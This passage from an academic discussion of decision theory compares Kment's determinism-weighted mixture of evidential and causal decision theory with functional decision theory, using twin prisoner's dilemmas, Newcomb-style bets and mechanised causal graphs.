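In his 2016 review of Ahmed's book, Joyce proposes another solution, which Fusco and Kment both discuss. He argues that if a deterministic law is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible for her, so she isn't really facing a decision. He concludes that she should compare her options assuming the law is false.

Kment answers Joyce with a bet on determinism itself. An agent who is almost certain of determinism can bet on it, winning a million dollars if it is true and nothing if it is false, or bet against it, losing a million if it is true and winning one dollar if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, the agent should ignore the case in which determinism is true, and so risk a million dollars to win one. His reasoning is even harder to apply when the agent has an exact twin, because if nothing determines her act, her twin isn't exact.

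Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose a narrower exclusion. When evaluating an option, the agent ignores any outcome that she is certain would break the laws. This handles Ahmed's bet on the past, because she no longer considers winning 10 or losing 10. It would also lead her to cooperate with an exact twin, because she would ignore outcomes in which she and the twin act differently.

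But Kment finds a bet that this rule doesn't handle. A coin tossed yesterday had a 60 per cent chance of tails. If the agent raises her arm, she wins a dollar if *N* is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins a dollar if *N* is true and the coin landed tails. Raising her arm means that *N* is false, so she would win only on heads, which is 40 per cent of the time. Keeping it down would win 60 per cent of the time. Yet each act could lead to a win or a loss without breaking any law, so the rule excludes nothing. CDT's probabilities therefore stay the same, and on them the expected winnings from raising her arm are $0.40 higher.

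### Kment's mixture of the two rules

Kment keeps the causal theorist's idea that an agent should accept what she can't influence, but he thinks CDT doesn't follow it consistently. He calls a fact "unaffected" if it is not an effect of her decision, such as a fact about the past, the laws, or what a twin does in another room. If she is certain of an unaffected fact, she should remain certain of it whichever option she supposes she takes. In Ahmed's bet on the past, she is certain that under the actual laws, *N* is false if she raises her arm. CDT nevertheless gives weight to the possibility that she raises it and *N* is true.

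For Kment, an option has a value only if it is compatible with all the unaffected facts, and its value is that of the outcome it would have together with them. The agent should therefore evaluate each option on the assumption that it is possible in this sense. He shows that, where the terms are defined, this amounts to a mixture of the two familiar rules:

U(option) = P(determined | possible) × EDT's value + P(not determined | possible) × CDT's value.

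An option is "determined" if the unaffected facts settle whether she takes it. She calculates EDT's value on the assumption that they do and CDT's value on the assumption that they don't. She then weights the two values by her credences in determinism and its opposite, given that the option is possible, so the weights can differ between her options.

With an exact twin, the agent knows that her program and inputs determine what she does, so EDT's value gets all the weight. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000 and defecting 1,000, so she should cooperate. Kment doesn't discuss twins, but he concludes that an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem if she is certain that unaffected facts determine her act. Since Lewis showed that the twin game is two Newcomb problems side by side, it would be hard for Kment to reject the same conclusion here.

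His rule also covers an agent who is unsure whether her act is determined. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *d* that the past determines both players' acts. If it does, the acts match, and both players are as likely to cooperate as to defect. Otherwise, nothing determines her act, and the twin is as likely to cooperate as to defect. If *d* is 0.5, cooperating is possible for her if nothing determines her act (probability 0.5) or if the past determines that she cooperates (0.25). Given that cooperating is possible, the probability that her act is determined is therefore 0.25/0.75, or one third.

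| *d* | Weight on EDT | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 526,316 | 474,684 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 666,667 | 334,333 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

She should cooperate once *d* exceeds about one in five hundred, so a slight suspicion that her act is determined is enough. But to find the weights, she needs the probability that the past determines her to cooperate, which is effectively an option probability. Someone who accepts the no-probability thesis can use Kment's rule without this probability only if she is certain that her act is determined or certain that it isn't.

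Kment considers the objection that his rule gives too much weight to the difference between an act that is nearly determined and one that is fully determined. Take a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and an agent who thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If the act she will take has a chance of 0.99 given the past, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. The values are the same at 0.999 and at 0.9999. When the past fully determines her act, they jump to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that her probability for a full box, given that an option is possible, jumps just as abruptly. This explains the jump in the values, but it doesn't make the resulting advice easier to believe. Under his rule, a convinced determinist should cooperate with someone whose probability of cooperating is 0.51 if she cooperates and 0.49 if she defects, while an agent who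 thinks her act has a chance of 0.9999 should defect against someone who almost always does what she does.

The rule also makes the medical cases a problem again for determinists. If Coco is certain that the past determines whether he eats chocolate, he should use EDT's values, which were −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining. He would then have to give up chocolate unless the tickle defence made the probabilities equal.

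Kment accepts some surprising advice himself. In one of his examples, there is a 60 per cent chance that *L* is true and determines the agent to deny it, a 10 per cent chance that *L* is true and determines her to assert it, and a 30 per cent chance that *L* is false and her act is undetermined. The assertion is correct with probability 10/40 given that asserting *L* is possible, and the denial is correct with probability 30/90 given that denying it is possible. On Kment's view, she should therefore deny *L*, although she is 70 per cent confident that it is true. Kment stipulates that if her act is undetermined, she has a one in seven chance of asserting *L*. She would then still be 70 per cent confident of *L* after learning that she had asserted it, so EDT recommends asserting it.

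### Varying the output of a shared function

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the choice of probabilities doesn't depend on determinism. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to regard her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and to choose the output that would have the best results. An exact twin computes the same function, so if the agent imagines the function returning "defect", she imagines both players defecting, and she therefore cooperates.

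Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between such acts "subjunctive dependence", and it doesn't require a common cause. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic separately, their calculators would still agree. Not every correlation is subjunctive dependence, though. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

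This distinction separates FDT from EDT, and from Kment's rule for determinists, in cases like Coco's. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. The lesion doesn't compute anybody's decision function, so an FDT agent uses the same probability of cancer for both options and smokes. They support the distinction by noting that a causal agent would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction is made, but would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since this wouldn't protect her from cancer. A causal theorist can explain this difference without FDT, however, because an early commitment causes the prediction. It doesn't follow that an agent who has made no commitment should take one box.

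A diagram makes clearer what FDT adds. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, start from ordinary causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised graph also has a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind a player's act is her policy, the rule that produces the act. The three theories then calculate different expected values:

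- EDT: E[payoff | act]
- CDT: E[payoff | do(act)]
- FDT: E[payoff | do(policy)]

The "do" marks an intervention, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs for twins with the same source code, and in both graphs the twins' acts jointly determine the payoff.

| | Physical graph | Logical graph |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | source code → agent's policy → agent's act | agent's policy → agent's act |
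| **Twin** | source code → twin's policy → twin's act | agent's policy → twin's policy → twin's act |

In the physical graph, setting the agent's policy changes only what her own copy of the code compiles into, while in the logical graph it changes how the code compiles everywhere. EDT favours cooperating and CDT favours defecting in both graphs, but setting the policy favours defecting in the physical graph and cooperating in the logical one. So the FDT agent cooperates because of the arrow from her policy to her twin's, which a causal theorist would not draw, and not merely because she varies her policy instead of her act. MacDermott and colleagues add that one could also imagine arrows in both directions, and that theirs reflects one particular agent's point of view.

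Given that arrow, FDT's calculation never divides by an option's probability, so FDT doesn't need that probability. The same is true with Soares and Fallenstein's graph. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the dependence to weaken gradually, with no jump at full determination, as the agent becomes less deterministic or the model of her becomes less accurate.

If the twin isn't exact, though, the agent needs a probability that the twin computes the same function as the agent. This probability has the same role as *s* in the model of an imperfect copy, and as with *s*, a record of matching choices is a poor guide to its value.

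She must also know what counts as the same function. Suppose she will cooperate. A program that always cooperates produces the same output as she does, but she has no reason to think that it would defect if she did. Another program runs her reasoning for up to one second and returns the result, or cooperates if the reasoning hasn't finished by then. Her reasoning takes half a second. If she imagines it ending in "defect", she must also imagine how long it takes. If it takes half a second, the program defects too, but if it takes two seconds, the program cooperates. She can't determine from her code which to imagine, because on these inputs it never returns "defect".

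Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such impossible suppositions and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They point out that it doesn't help the agent to suppose instead that she used a different function, because she would have to imagine every predictor of her actual function treating it as the different one. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But besides deriving what follows from her supposition, as a mathematician would, the agent must decide which other facts about her reasoning would change. She can leave that open when she faces an exact twin, because however her function came to return "defect", his would do so in the same way.
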